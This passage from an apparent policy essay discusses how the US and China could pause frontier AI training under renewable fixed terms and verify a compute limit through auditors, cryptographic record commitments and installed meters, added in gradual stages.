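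For a pause without inspection, a short, renewable fixed term seems the most practical of these designs. Governments could review the evidence at each renewal rather than resume training at every alarm, and a mistake would set them back weeks or months rather than years. Each government would still end its pause early if it found clear proof of a large violation, so the design only reduces the problem of trust.

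### Adding limited checks

Governments have options between full inspection and none. In November 2026, the Safe AI Forum, an organisation that works on international AI safety, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by Chinese, American and other researchers. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) draw on past cooperation to explore what joint verification can and cannot achieve. They examine how to turn broad goals into concrete, checkable claims, and discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They caution that the methods vary in maturity and that the two countries need research on verification that both can trust.

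The sample notice already contains a suitable claim, which is that the run will use no more than 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. For oversight, an auditor accepted by both governments could read the job records and report only whether the total stayed within that limit. For proof, the developer might commit to its records in a sealed digital form before the run and later show that a sample of them matched the work its chips had done. For infrastructure, the developer could install a meter or a network limit after both sides had examined it.

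The governments could add such checks gradually, starting with only notices and a right to ask questions. If the answers proved reliable, each might open one commercial site with no military work to an auditor, and later allow measuring devices there. A government would risk few secrets at each stage, and could refuse the next one while continuing to give notices. But success at the open site would be no evidence of compliance at the closed ones, and a government planning to cheat would have a strong reason to follow the rules at its open site.
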